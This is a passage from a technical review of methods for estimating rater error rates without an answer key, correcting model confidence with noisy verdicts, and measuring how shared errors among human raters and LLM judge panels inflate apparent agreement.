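With rates of 0.69, 0.579 and 0.5127, these equations again give a + b = 1.1 and ab = 0.18, so either a = 0.20, b = 0.90 and p = 0.7, or the mirror image, a = 0.90, b = 0.20 and p = 0.3.

The assumption is reasonable for photographs, since two very similar pictures usually show the same kind of animal. It is much less safe for written answers. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by one word, but only the first is true. When neighbours differ in truth, the method counts the difference in their labels as rater error. If each item in a cluster independently had a 10% chance of differing from the cluster's usual label, raters who never made a mistake would appear to have a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

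Nguyen and colleagues also use neighbours, estimating each item's distribution of labels from its own label and those of similar items. They then generate the additional labels artificially. These labels contain no new human judgment, so this method also assumes that similar items get similar labels.

### Models of difficulty

Another approach gives each item a difficulty. A model called GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties", puts the probability that a rater judges an item correctly at

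1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is larger for easier items. A rater with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.1. All the raters do worse on hard items, which is more realistic than fixed error rates.

But β is always positive, so difficulty can only lower a capable rater's accuracy towards 50%, never below it. GLAD therefore cannot represent an item that capable raters are more likely to get wrong than right. In the programming study, 90% of the programmers who saw one particular incorrect assertion accepted it. Given those verdicts, GLAD would assign the assertion a probability near 1 of being correct and rate it as easy to judge.

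A more flexible kind of model gives each item its own tendency to attract particular wrong labels. It can in principle represent a trap, but it has many more unknowns, and the review by Ibrahim and colleagues lists no identifiability guarantee for it or for GLAD. In that review, the flexible model left 8.3% of labels wrong on the collection where EM with the Dawid–Skene model left 12.0% wrong, but it did slightly worse than EM on the other two collections.

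### A test with 451,200 judgments

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of these ideas. The researchers asked 376 people to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s. Half the claims were true, and the researchers knew which ones. Participants had 20 seconds to rate the probability that each claim was true by clicking on a scale from 0 to 100%. Everyone judged every claim, which produced 451,200 ratings.

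Their method without an answer key extends Dawid and Skene's. It uses EM to jointly estimate whether each claim is true and how often each participant gives each range of ratings to true claims and to false ones.

| Method | Truth labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | None | about 62% |
| Majority vote, 10 or more ratings per claim | None | about 70% |
| Average rating, 100 ratings per claim | None | about 75% |
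| Correcting each person's calibration, then combining, 50 or more ratings | 600 claims | about 82% |
| EM, 50 or more ratings | None | about 83% |

EM did as well as the method given the truth of 600 other claims, with no significant difference at any number of ratings. This is good evidence that we can learn a great deal about who is reliable from agreement alone. Using the percentages also helped, since EM on the full ratings beat the original Dawid–Skene model on ratings reduced to "true" or "false".

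EM's probabilities were less reliable than its classifications. They were overconfident, so claims that received a high probability were true less often than that probability implied. Stinson and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of conditional independence, because people draw on overlapping evidence and EM counts it more than once. The majority vote shows that the assumption is far from true. The majority was right 70% of the time, but if each of 101 people had an independent 62% chance of being right on every claim, it would have been right about 99% of the time.

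The researchers corrected the overconfidence by fitting a calibration curve to a small set of claims whose truth was known (50 according to the main text, 100 according to a figure caption). The corrected probabilities were close to calibrated on 950 other claims. In this study, agreement among raters was enough to sort claims into true and false, but calibrated probabilities still required a small answer key.

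The table lists what can be learned from verdicts under each pattern of rater error. Except where noted, it assumes conditional independence, and identifying a and b without anchors also requires knowing that one rater does better than chance.

| Pattern of rater error and available verdicts | Independent numbers | Unknowns | What enough verdicts would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant a and b; one rater, two groups | 2 | 4 | Only a range of possible values |
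| Constant a and b; one rater, with typical anchor points | 4 | 4 | a, b and each group's share of correct answers |
| Constant a and b; two raters, one group | 3 | 5 | Only a range; not even which rater is better |
| Constant a and b; two raters, two groups with different shares correct | 6 | 6 | Everything, with no check on the assumptions |
| Constant a and b; three informative raters | 7 | 7 | Everything, with no check on the assumptions |
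| Constant a and b; four informative raters | 15 | 9 | Everything, with some checks |
| Item-dependent; one verdict per answer | 1 for each kind of answer | 3 for each kind | Only the acceptance rate |
| Item-dependent; three informative verdicts per answer from interchangeable raters | 3 for each kind of answer | 3 for each kind | a(x), b(x) and p(x) for each kind, but not the truth of a single answer |
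| Constant a and b; one verdict per answer, neighbours share the same truth | 3 | 3 | a, b and the share correct, if the neighbours really do match |
| Difficulty varies, as in GLAD | Depends on the design | Ability per rater, difficulty per item | No general guarantee; misleading items look correct |
| Shared error | Depends on the design | More than under independence | In general, neither the error rates nor the truth |

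## How is confidence corrected once error rates are estimated, and how well does it work?

Raters accept answers that have a true chance p of being correct at the rate a + (b − a)p. Once a developer has estimated a and b, subtracting a from the acceptance rate and dividing by b − a gives back p. But this division also magnifies chance variation in the verdicts and any error in the estimated rates.

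### The corrected label

The same operation works on a single verdict A. The corrected label is

U = (A − a)/(b − a)

For the raters in the worked example (a = 0.20, b = 0.90), an acceptance counts as 0.80/0.70 = 1.143 and a rejection as −0.20/0.70 = −0.286. Neither number makes sense as a description of one answer, but the averages come out right:

- Incorrect answers: 0.20 × 1.143 + 0.80 × (−0.286) = 0
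- Correct answers: 0.90 × 1.143 + 0.10 × (−0.286) = 1

If a share p of a group's answers is correct, the average corrected label for the group is therefore p.

The variance of a corrected label is q(1 − q)/(b − a)², where q is the acceptance rate, so it grows quickly as b and a get closer. For answers with a 0.10 chance of being correct, a developer using the raters above needs about 4.5 times as many verdicts as true labels to estimate that chance equally precisely. With the rates Kaufman and colleagues measured among programmers (a = 0.51, b = 0.74), an acceptance counts as 2.13 and a rejection as −2.22, and the developer needs 52 times as many. With 100 of those programmers' verdicts, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.22, too large to be useful when the true share is 0.10.

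If several raters judge each answer, the developer can average their corrected labels. Hanada and Futami show that if the raters err independently, the best fixed weights are inversely proportional to the variance that each rater's errors add. Suppose half the answers are correct. One rater marks 20% of the wrong answers and 90% of the correct answers as correct, while another marks 40% and 75%. The first rater then gets 87% of the weight.

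### Measuring calibration to truth

To estimate the ECE against truth, Hanada and Futami replace the true labels in the usual formula with corrected labels. In the worked example's batch, the trained model's confidence was 0.27 for half the answers and 0.865 for the rest. The corrected labels average 0.10 for the first half and 0.95 for the second, so the noise-corrected ECE is 0.1275, which equals the true ECE.

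The method assumes that a rater's error rates do not vary with the model's confidence, among correct answers or among incorrect ones. If the developer already knows a and b, shared mistakes among raters do not bias the result. Whether raters' errors are independent given the truth matters when the developer has to estimate the rates from the verdicts alone.

Hanada and Futami prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the estimate differs from the true ECE by no more than the sum of three terms:

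- **Binning:** L × h, where h is the width of the widest confidence band and L limits how fast the gap between confidence and truth can change as confidence changes.
- **Sampling:** B × √(2(M ln 2 + ln(2/η))/n), where M is the number of bands, n is the number of answers and B is the weighted average of 1/(b − a) over the raters.
- **Error in the rates:** the larger of a rater's two errors, in a or in b, divided by the estimated b − a and averaged over the raters with the same weights.

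The guarantee is loose. With one rater from the worked example, ten bands, 4,000 answers and η = 0.05, the sampling term alone is 0.104, which is bigger than many calibration errors one would want to measure.

Collecting more verdicts for the evaluation doesn't reduce the third term unless it also improves the estimated rates. Suppose the developer believes a is 0.25 when it is 0.20. The estimated share of correct answers in the low-confidence half is then 0.03 instead of 0.10, while the estimate for the other half hardly changes (0.946 instead of 0.95). Mistakes in a mostly affect groups where few answers are correct, and mistakes in b mostly affect groups where most are.

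In simulations, the estimates were much closer to the true ECE than the bound requires. Hanada and Futami kept the model fixed and varied the truth so that the model's true ECE was 0, 0.090 or 0.083. Three simulated raters wrongly accepted between 8% and 18% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected between 6% and 16% of correct ones. The researchers used the same 8,000 answers to estimate the raters' error rates and to measure the ECE. Over 200 repetitions, the average error was about 0.004 in each of the two miscalibrated cases.

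The average ECE estimate for the perfectly calibrated model was 0.013 rather than zero, because the ECE adds up absolute gaps and chance variation can only push it up from zero. A noise-corrected ECE of 0.01 on a dataset of this size is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. In one of the miscalibrated cases, majority voting did nearly as well as the correction, because two out of three raters this accurate are seldom wrong on the same item.

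### Recalibrating a finished model

The same labels can be used to adjust a model's confidence. The simplest method is fixed-bin recalibration, which replaces every confidence in a band with the band's average corrected label, limited to the range 0 to 1. The alternatives are temperature scaling, which rescales the log-odds, and Platt scaling, which also adds a constant.

Hanada and Futami's four-dataset experiment, described earlier, also tested recalibration to corrected labels. The datasets cover income, credit-card default, mortgages and medical care. The researchers trained six kinds of model on the original labels, gave each item two to four simulated raters, and estimated the raters' error rates from their verdicts. "Naive" methods fit the average verdict, and "corrected" ones fit the corrected labels. The table gives the ECE on separate test items, measured against their original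 labels, in hundredths, so 6.58 means 0.0658.

| Dataset | Before | Fixed-bin, naive | Fixed-bin, corrected | Platt, corrected | Temperature, naive | Temperature, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 | 2.35 | 12.22 | 3.00 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 | 2.37 | 12.50 | 5.54 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 | 1.96 | 15.33 | 4.44 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 | 3.37 | 19.12 | 12.09 |

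Corrected fixed-bin recalibration removed most of the error on every dataset. But it gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, so the recalibrated scores can separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's original scores.

Corrected temperature scaling made the model's calibration worse on the medical dataset, MEPS, but the correction itself probably didn't cause this. In another simulation, where the ECE started at 0.114, temperature scaling on corrected labels reduced it to 0.066, and temperature scaling on the true labels did no better. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.010 on corrected labels and 0.006 on true ones. Even with true labels, temperature scaling can't move all the confidences up or down together. It also minimises log loss, and a lower log loss doesn't guarantee a lower ECE.

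In these tests, the correction was only slightly less accurate when the raters' error rates had to be estimated. With estimated rates, the noise-corrected ECE was on average within 0.004 to 0.006 of the ECE against the original labels, compared with 0.002 to 0.003 with the true rates. But the simulated raters erred independently and at fixed rates, as the method assumes, so the results confirm that the arithmetic works and don't show whether people err in this way.

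The test on real human labels, with CIFAR-10N's photographs of animals and vehicles, is therefore more interesting. Hanada and Futami estimated error rates from the responses alone and kept the dataset's reference labels for scoring. Here is the ECE of the fixed-bin versions, again in hundredths:

| Version | Against reference labels | Against average human response | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
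| Before recalibration | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| Naive | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| Corrected | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |

Correction reduced the error against the reference labels but worsened agreement with the raters, while naive recalibration did the reverse. A developer who scored the three versions against the raters' responses would have chosen the worst and rejected the best. The noise-corrected ECE ranked all three correctly without using reference labels.

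This is encouraging because nobody designed the errors to suit the method. In fact, earlier work on the ten-category version of these labels found that people's errors depend on the image. But the test is an easy one, because merging the ten categories into animals and vehicles removes confusions such as cat with dog, and few photographs of trucks look like animals. Judging a long answer or a piece of code is much harder, and people may accept half of the wrong ones.

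### Training with a corrected loss

A developer who hasn't finished training can correct the loss instead. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues introduced the general method in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). It replaces the loss on a verdict with a weighted combination of the loss for a correct answer and the loss for an incorrect one. In the worked example, the loss for an accepted answer becomes

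1.143 × (loss if correct) − 0.143 × (loss if incorrect)

The weights are U and 1 − U, so the average over many verdicts equals the loss on the true labels. Natarajan and colleagues also prove limits on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one available, which loosen in proportion to 1/(b − a).

With log loss, the minus sign makes the corrected loss for an accepted answer fall without limit as the model's confidence approaches 1. The loss is −0.21 at a confidence of 0.90 and −0.65 at 0.99. Averaged over many similar answers, the loss is still lowest at the right confidence, but a large network can memorise individual verdicts and lower its training loss indefinitely by pushing its confidences towards 0 or 1 to match them. Hanada and Futami avoid this when they recalibrate with this loss by keeping confidences away from 0 and 1.

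In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) describe a way to avoid this problem. They call the loss above the "backward" correction and compare it with a "forward" correction, which changes the prediction instead. If the model gives a confidence of 0.10, the forward correction converts it to 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.27 and scores that figure against the verdict with ordinary log loss. The average loss is lowest when the converted figure matches the acceptance rate, which happens when the model's own output matches the true chance of correctness. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses the model's output directly.

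Forward correction usually did better in their experiments, although both methods are exact with unlimited data. The experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, but they show how much the correction depends on good estimates of the error rates. On film reviews, flipping 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other cut a simple network's accuracy from 86.7% to 58.1%. Forward correction raised it to 80.9% with the true rates but only to 73.0% with estimated ones. On an image classification task with 100 categories and heavy label noise, forward correction reached 68.4% with the true rates. With estimated rates it reached 15.9%, slightly below the 17.1% of an uncorrected network.

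The gain was also small when the errors were real. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, using error rates calculated from 50,000 images that also had curated labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 curated labels alone gave 75.2%, so in this case the good labels were worth more as training data than as a way to correct the bad ones. (Training on both gave 80.4%.)

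### Can one error rate do the job?

Penso uses a simpler correction for medical images. It assumes that a label is wrong with probability e, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 diagnoses. A correct prediction then matches its label with probability b = 1 − e, and an incorrect one matches by chance with probability a = e/(k − 1). With seven diagnoses and 20% of labels wrong, b = 0.80 and a = 0.033, so a band in which 70% of predictions match their labels has an estimated accuracy of 87%.

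Penso's method chooses the temperature that gives the lowest corrected ECE. For one network on a skin-lesion dataset with 20% of labels wrong, the ECE was 0.017 before any adjustment. Ordinary temperature scaling raised it to 0.165. The wrong labels made the network look less accurate than it was, and therefore overconfident, so scaling reduced its confidence sharply. Penso's method gave an ECE of 0.014, and temperature scaling on clean labels gave 0.006.

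That network had learned from clean labels, and the method used the true noise level. Penso then trained networks on noisy labels too and estimated the error rates during training. This worked on most datasets but failed on a chest X-ray dataset in which more than 60% of the images show no disease. With 5% of labels wrong, the corrected method gave an ECE of 0.129 using the estimated error rates and 0.043 using the true ones, while ordinary temperature scaling gave 0.057. Penso attributes the failure to class imbalance, which made the estimated rates unreliable. Many collections of model answers are also unbalanced, since strong models get most questions right.

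Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts with a single error rate also assumes that raters accept incorrect assertions at the same rate as they reject correct ones. The programmers accepted 51% of incorrect assertions and rejected 26% of correct ones. If half the assertions are correct, they accept 62.5% overall and their average error rate is 38.5%. Using that average for both kinds of error gives (0.625 − 0.385)/0.23 = 1.04, an impossible estimate that 104% of the assertions are correct.

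### Ignoring the verdicts that contradict the model

Another approach needs no error rates. *LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to labels that are unlikely given the model's confidence. It computes each label's log loss under that confidence and converts it to a weight between 0.05 and 1, with higher losses getting lower weights. It then fits a never-decreasing curve from confidence to the weighted labels.

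They tested it on nine small datasets, flipping between 10% and 40% of the labels used for both training and recalibration. Averaged over all the tests with random forests, the method cut the ECE against clean labels from 0.188 to 0.113. An ordinary unweighted curve gave 0.147, and one fitted to clean labels gave 0.057. The results got worse as noise increased:

| Labels flipped | ECE before | ECE after loss weighting |
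|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.198 |

The method also handled symmetric errors much better (0.191 to 0.080) than errors that fell mostly on one class (0.185 to 0.146). Ignoring contradictions pushes confidence towards 0 and 1, and symmetric errors push it towards the middle, so the two effects partly cancel. Real raters' errors often fall mostly on one class, as the programmers' did.

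Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a surprising label may be wrong or may belong to a hard example. More important here, the model may be confidently mistaken and the rater may have correctly rejected its answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.95, only 70 are correct, and the raters make no mistakes. The 30 rejections have a much higher loss than the acceptances. If these answers are the whole recalibration set, the formula gives each acceptance a weight of 0.5 and each rejection a weight of 0.05. The weighted share of acceptances is 35/36.5, or 0.96, so the method would raise the confidence slightly when it should cut it to 0.70.

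Liu and colleagues also tried a version that moves back towards the original confidence if the model and the labels disagree too often. It had a slightly higher average ECE (0.122) but did better on log loss. It wouldn't have helped with these 100 answers, because the original confidence is the problem.

### Correct average rates can still mislead

Estimating a and b perfectly is not enough if they vary with something that also affects confidence. If the plain and polished answers from earlier are equally common, raters accept 50% of all incorrect answers and 92% of all correct ones.

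A developer who knows these two averages would correct the acceptance rates as follows:

| Answers | True chance | Acceptance rate | Corrected with average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.62 | (0.62 − 0.50)/0.42 = 0.29 |
| Polished | 0.40 | 0.80 | (0.80 − 0.50)/0.42 = 0.71 |

The correction brings the overall average to the right value, 0.50, but raises the ECE against truth from 0.21 to 0.31. It treats the whole difference in acceptance as a difference in correctness and then magnifies it, even though most of that difference came from the raters' bias toward polish.

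With separate rates for polished answers (0.70 and 0.95), the correction gives (0.80 − 0.70)/0.25 = 0.40, which is exactly right. Menon and colleagues give the general form of the corrected loss for error rates that vary by item, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) also describes loss correction with such rates. To use either, the developer has to know which features of an answer mislead raters, and by how much.

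## What if raters make the same mistakes?

Estimating raters' error rates from how often they agree requires them to make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every rater judges an answer by whether it looks right, and that 20% of incorrect answers look right and 5% of correct answers look wrong. Raters also make individual slips, so each accepts 90% of the answers that look right and 10% of those that look wrong.

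The raters' verdicts are independent among answers that look right, and also among answers that look wrong. The verdicts therefore fit the Dawid–Skene model perfectly, but the two classes it recovers are "looks right" and "looks wrong". The model estimates that every rater accepts 10% of incorrect answers (a = 0.10) and 90% of correct ones (b = 0.90). The raters actually accept 26% of incorrect answers (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) and 86% of correct ones.

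A developer who corrects confidence with the estimated rates gets the chance that an answer looks right, which is 0.20 + 0.75p, where p is the true chance that it is correct. A corrected confidence of 0.30 therefore corresponds to a true chance of 0.10/0.75, or about 0.133. The noise-corrected ECE is still zero because it uses the same estimated rates.

Nothing in the verdicts shows this. If 57.5% of all answers look right, each row below produces exactly the same verdicts, however many raters there are:

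| Incorrect answers that look right | Correct answers that look wrong | Share correct overall | Share correct at confidence 0.30 | True a | True b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 5% | 50.0% | 0.133 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0% | 39.3% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 0% | 25% | 76.7% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

When raters make the same mistakes, adding more of them raises the developer's confidence but barely changes how often the accepted answers are correct. Under the Dawid–Skene model, an answer that three raters all accept has a 99.9% chance of being correct. In the second row's scenario, only 82.5% of such answers are correct, and unlimited raters would raise that only to 82.6%.

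### Estimated error rates tend to be too low

In the second row, the model understates both kinds of error. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) extends a 1988 result by Uebersax that explains why this is common. The basic result requires that the rater do no worse than chance according to the fitted model (b is at least a), and that the truth have no further influence on the verdicts once the latent class is fixed.

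Some incorrect answers fall in the latent class that the model labels correct. Raters accept these at the estimated rate b and the other incorrect answers at the estimated rate a. The true false-acceptance rate is a weighted average of these two rates, so it can't be lower than the estimated a. In the example it is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26. The same argument applies to wrongful rejections.

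Medical researchers use these models to judge diagnostic tests when they have no gold standard, meaning a test accurate enough to treat as the truth. Sometimes they do have one and can check the model. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, analysed three hearing tests given to 666 people. Spencer sets the two sets of estimates side by side:

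| Test | False positives, latent-class model | False positives, gold standard | Missed cases, latent-class model | Missed cases, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model's estimate of the share of impaired hearing was also higher, at 54% compared with 42% by the gold standard. Together, these figures imply that the chance of impairment after a positive result on test 1 is 88% according to the model and 55% according to the gold standard. Pepe and Janes derived formulas for the three-test estimates and concluded that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails.

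A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates illustrates shared error. Researchers asked the graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, then checked the university's records. According to Spencer, the model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the people with such a grade and the third missed 1.2%, but the records showed that they missed 26.2% and 25.0%. Someone who hides or has forgotten a bad grade will presumably deny it however the question is worded, and the model counts consistent denials as evidence that there was no bad grade.

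Even when the estimates are precise, what they measure may be unclear. Two statisticians applied the two-group method to 411 American burglary and car-theft trials in which both the jury and the judge had given a verdict. They estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted 1.2%. But judge and jury had heard the same evidence. If the evidence against an innocent person was convincing, both would probably have convicted, and the model would have classed that person as guilty.

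Spencer's result is a tendency with exceptions. A developer can use the fitted rates to check whether a rater appears to beat chance, but checking the second condition requires knowing the truth. Spencer constructs a case in which some feature of an item determines the verdict and remains related to the truth within a latent class. In that case, the model's estimate of the false-positive rate is close to 100% when the true rate is 50%.

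### When only some raters share mistakes

A smaller group of raters may also share mistakes. Suppose three raters each have a = 0.20 and b = 0.90, half the answers are correct, and raters 1 and 2 always give the same verdict, perhaps because they rely on the same website. The Dawid–Skene model can fit two raters who never disagree only by treating both as perfect. It then fits the data exactly, but rater 3, who is just as good as the other two, appears to accept 28% of incorrect answers and reject 23% of correct ones.

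With a fourth rater of the same quality who works independently, the model no longer fits perfectly, but the mismatch is misleading. Raters 3 and 4 jointly accept 42.5% of answers, while the model predicts 36.3%. It predicts the agreement between raters 1 and 2 exactly. A developer looking for the pair with unexplained agreement would therefore pick the two raters who worked independently.

In simulations, standard checks for dependence between tests often flag the wrong pair. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, generated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which agreed on diseased patients more often than independent tests would. They fitted a model that assumes independence and applied three standard checks to each pair of tests. The checks flagged the dependent pair in 10–12% of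 datasets and the pair made up of the other two tests in 50–65%, depending on the check.

Checks of overall fit did better, detecting a problem in 65–74% of datasets, so a developer would often learn that something was wrong but not what it was. The model typically overestimated the dependent tests' sensitivity, the share of diseased patients they detect, by about 9 percentage points, and in the worst settings by about 40. It also tended to underestimate how well the independent tests identified healthy patients. Spencer's inequality therefore doesn't cover the independent members of a panel, whose errors the model may overstate.

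Model misfit is harder to detect in smaller datasets. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) ran simulations based on three real studies and found that fit tests lacked the power to detect relevant violations of the model's assumptions at the sample sizes such studies usually have.

A developer who suspects shared error and wants to model it has to choose a model, and the choice can greatly affect the results. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that, with only a few tests, models that assume different patterns of dependence can fit about equally well but give different error rates, so the data may not show which model to use.

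Estimates of a test's accuracy can depend heavily on which errors the tests are assumed to share. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed data on 320 patients in Thailand who had taken a culture test and four blood tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They estimated that culture detects 60% of infected patients assuming the blood tests share errors only on infected patients, 74% assuming they do so only on uninfected patients, and 67% assuming they do so on both. The third model predicted the data best, but the other two did nearly as well.

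### Is it still better than trusting one rater?

Assuming that errors are independent may still be better than treating one imperfect judge as perfect. Keddie and colleagues also simulated 500 patients who took a culture test and four similar blood tests. When they treated culture as perfect, although it missed 35% of infections, their estimates of the blood tests' specificity (the share of uninfected patients who test negative) were 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. When they treated all five tests as imperfect, with independent errors, about 95% of the intervals for specificity contained the true value, even when the blood tests shared errors.

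When the blood tests shared errors on infected patients, only 8% of the independence model's intervals for culture's specificity (the share of uninfected patients with a negative culture) contained the true value. Still, Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly assuming that one test is perfect.

For a model's confidence, treating one rater as perfect means training on that rater's verdicts and leaving them uncorrected. Here is what each approach gives for the raters who go by appearance:

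| True chance of being correct | Confidence trained on one rater's verdicts | Confidence corrected with the estimated rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.133 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.575 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The correction removes the raters' individual mistakes but leaves the ones they share. It brings confidence closer to the true chance of being correct at both ends of the scale, but moves it slightly further away when that chance is between about 0.40 and 0.71. In this example, the reply holds for most answers, but the corrected figures are still too far off to use as probabilities of being correct.

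The simulation also had more favorable conditions than many rating projects would. Its culture test shared no errors with the blood tests, which gave the model an independent point of comparison. A panel of raters with the same training and sources may not include anyone whose errors are independent of the others'.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Shared error is easiest to measure in panels of AI judges, which are language models that evaluate answers in place of people, because researchers can have every judge assess every item and compare the verdicts with reference labels.

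They usually summarise the result as an effective number of votes. If k judges have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The panel therefore carries as much information about the average as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. For the raters who go by appearance, the correlation on incorrect answers is 0.53, so a panel of any size is worth fewer than 1.9 independent raters on those answers.

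*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgments per item. A judge made an error when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

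Unanimity was much weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. Some of these items have no clear right answer, but the effective number of judges was just as low (1.99) on a separate test with fixed correct answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation of their errors to 0.46.

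The Dawid–Skene model didn't help much. It scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below the simple majority, and gained at most 0.8 percentage points on the other three. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires reference labels, gave 72.2% on the main dataset.

More accurate judges can be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that pick the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs of leading models from different companies had an average error correlation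 of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

The correlation also affects significance tests. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 examples, their 1,000 verdicts are not independent observations. On one kind of task, Hossain and colleagues found that the difference between the systems was significant in 79% of repeated samples when the test treated every verdict as independent, and in 52% when it counted each example once. On mathematics, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

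An effective number of 3.5 doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten, and it doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. Adding the five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues show that if errors become concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

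### What two matching verdicts can prove

Both studies needed reference labels to calculate the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask how much shared error a developer can establish without labels. They study false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

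e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the first model makes every error the second makes.

Their method tests each model on a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

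But if "smaller" is true and both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts are consistent even though both models are wrong. The same verdicts would be correct if "larger" were true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone therefore cannot determine how often such shared errors occur. The only guaranteed upper limit is the rate at which the two models agree on a claim, which was usually far too high to be useful.

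They tested 15 open models. On three of the datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", they found that 8% to 37% of the claims accepted by both models in a typical pair were false. The method's guaranteed minimum was only 2% to 11%. They also used the Dawid–Skene model to estimate an upper limit on false agreement, but on a set of film reviews the true rate exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs.

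Choosing models from different families barely reduced false agreement. In one comparison, based on judgments read from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With a second way of reading the activity, false agreement was slightly higher across families. About half of false agreement came from the models' individual error rates, which mixing families does not lower.

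### Does this apply to people?

The algebra applies to any set of verdicts, so ten people who judge the same 100 answers do not provide 1,000 independent observations either. But the correlations were measured between language models, which learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, and there is no reason to expect people's errors to be correlated to the same degree.

Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled judgments of the 100 people and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of the same 100. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the reference label and counts as correct. The estimate therefore reflects variation in how much items divide people, but not mistakes that most people make.

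Better evidence comes from the general-knowledge test with 376 people described earlier, because the researchers knew which claims were true. The majority was right about 70% of the time. A majority of three people would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of five 72%, if each person judged independently and was right 62% of the time. By this measure, a large crowd was only about as accurate as four independent people.

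Expectation–maximisation clearly beat majority voting in that study but barely helped with Kohli's AI judges. One likely reason is that the people varied more in how much they knew, so agreement among the well-informed stood out. Raters on a single project may be more alike, since they often have the same instructions, time limit and search engine, and may have learned the same misconceptions at school. All 12 people with teaching experience accepted the same error about meiosis, and most of the students surveyed about *Spartacus* named the same wrong actor.

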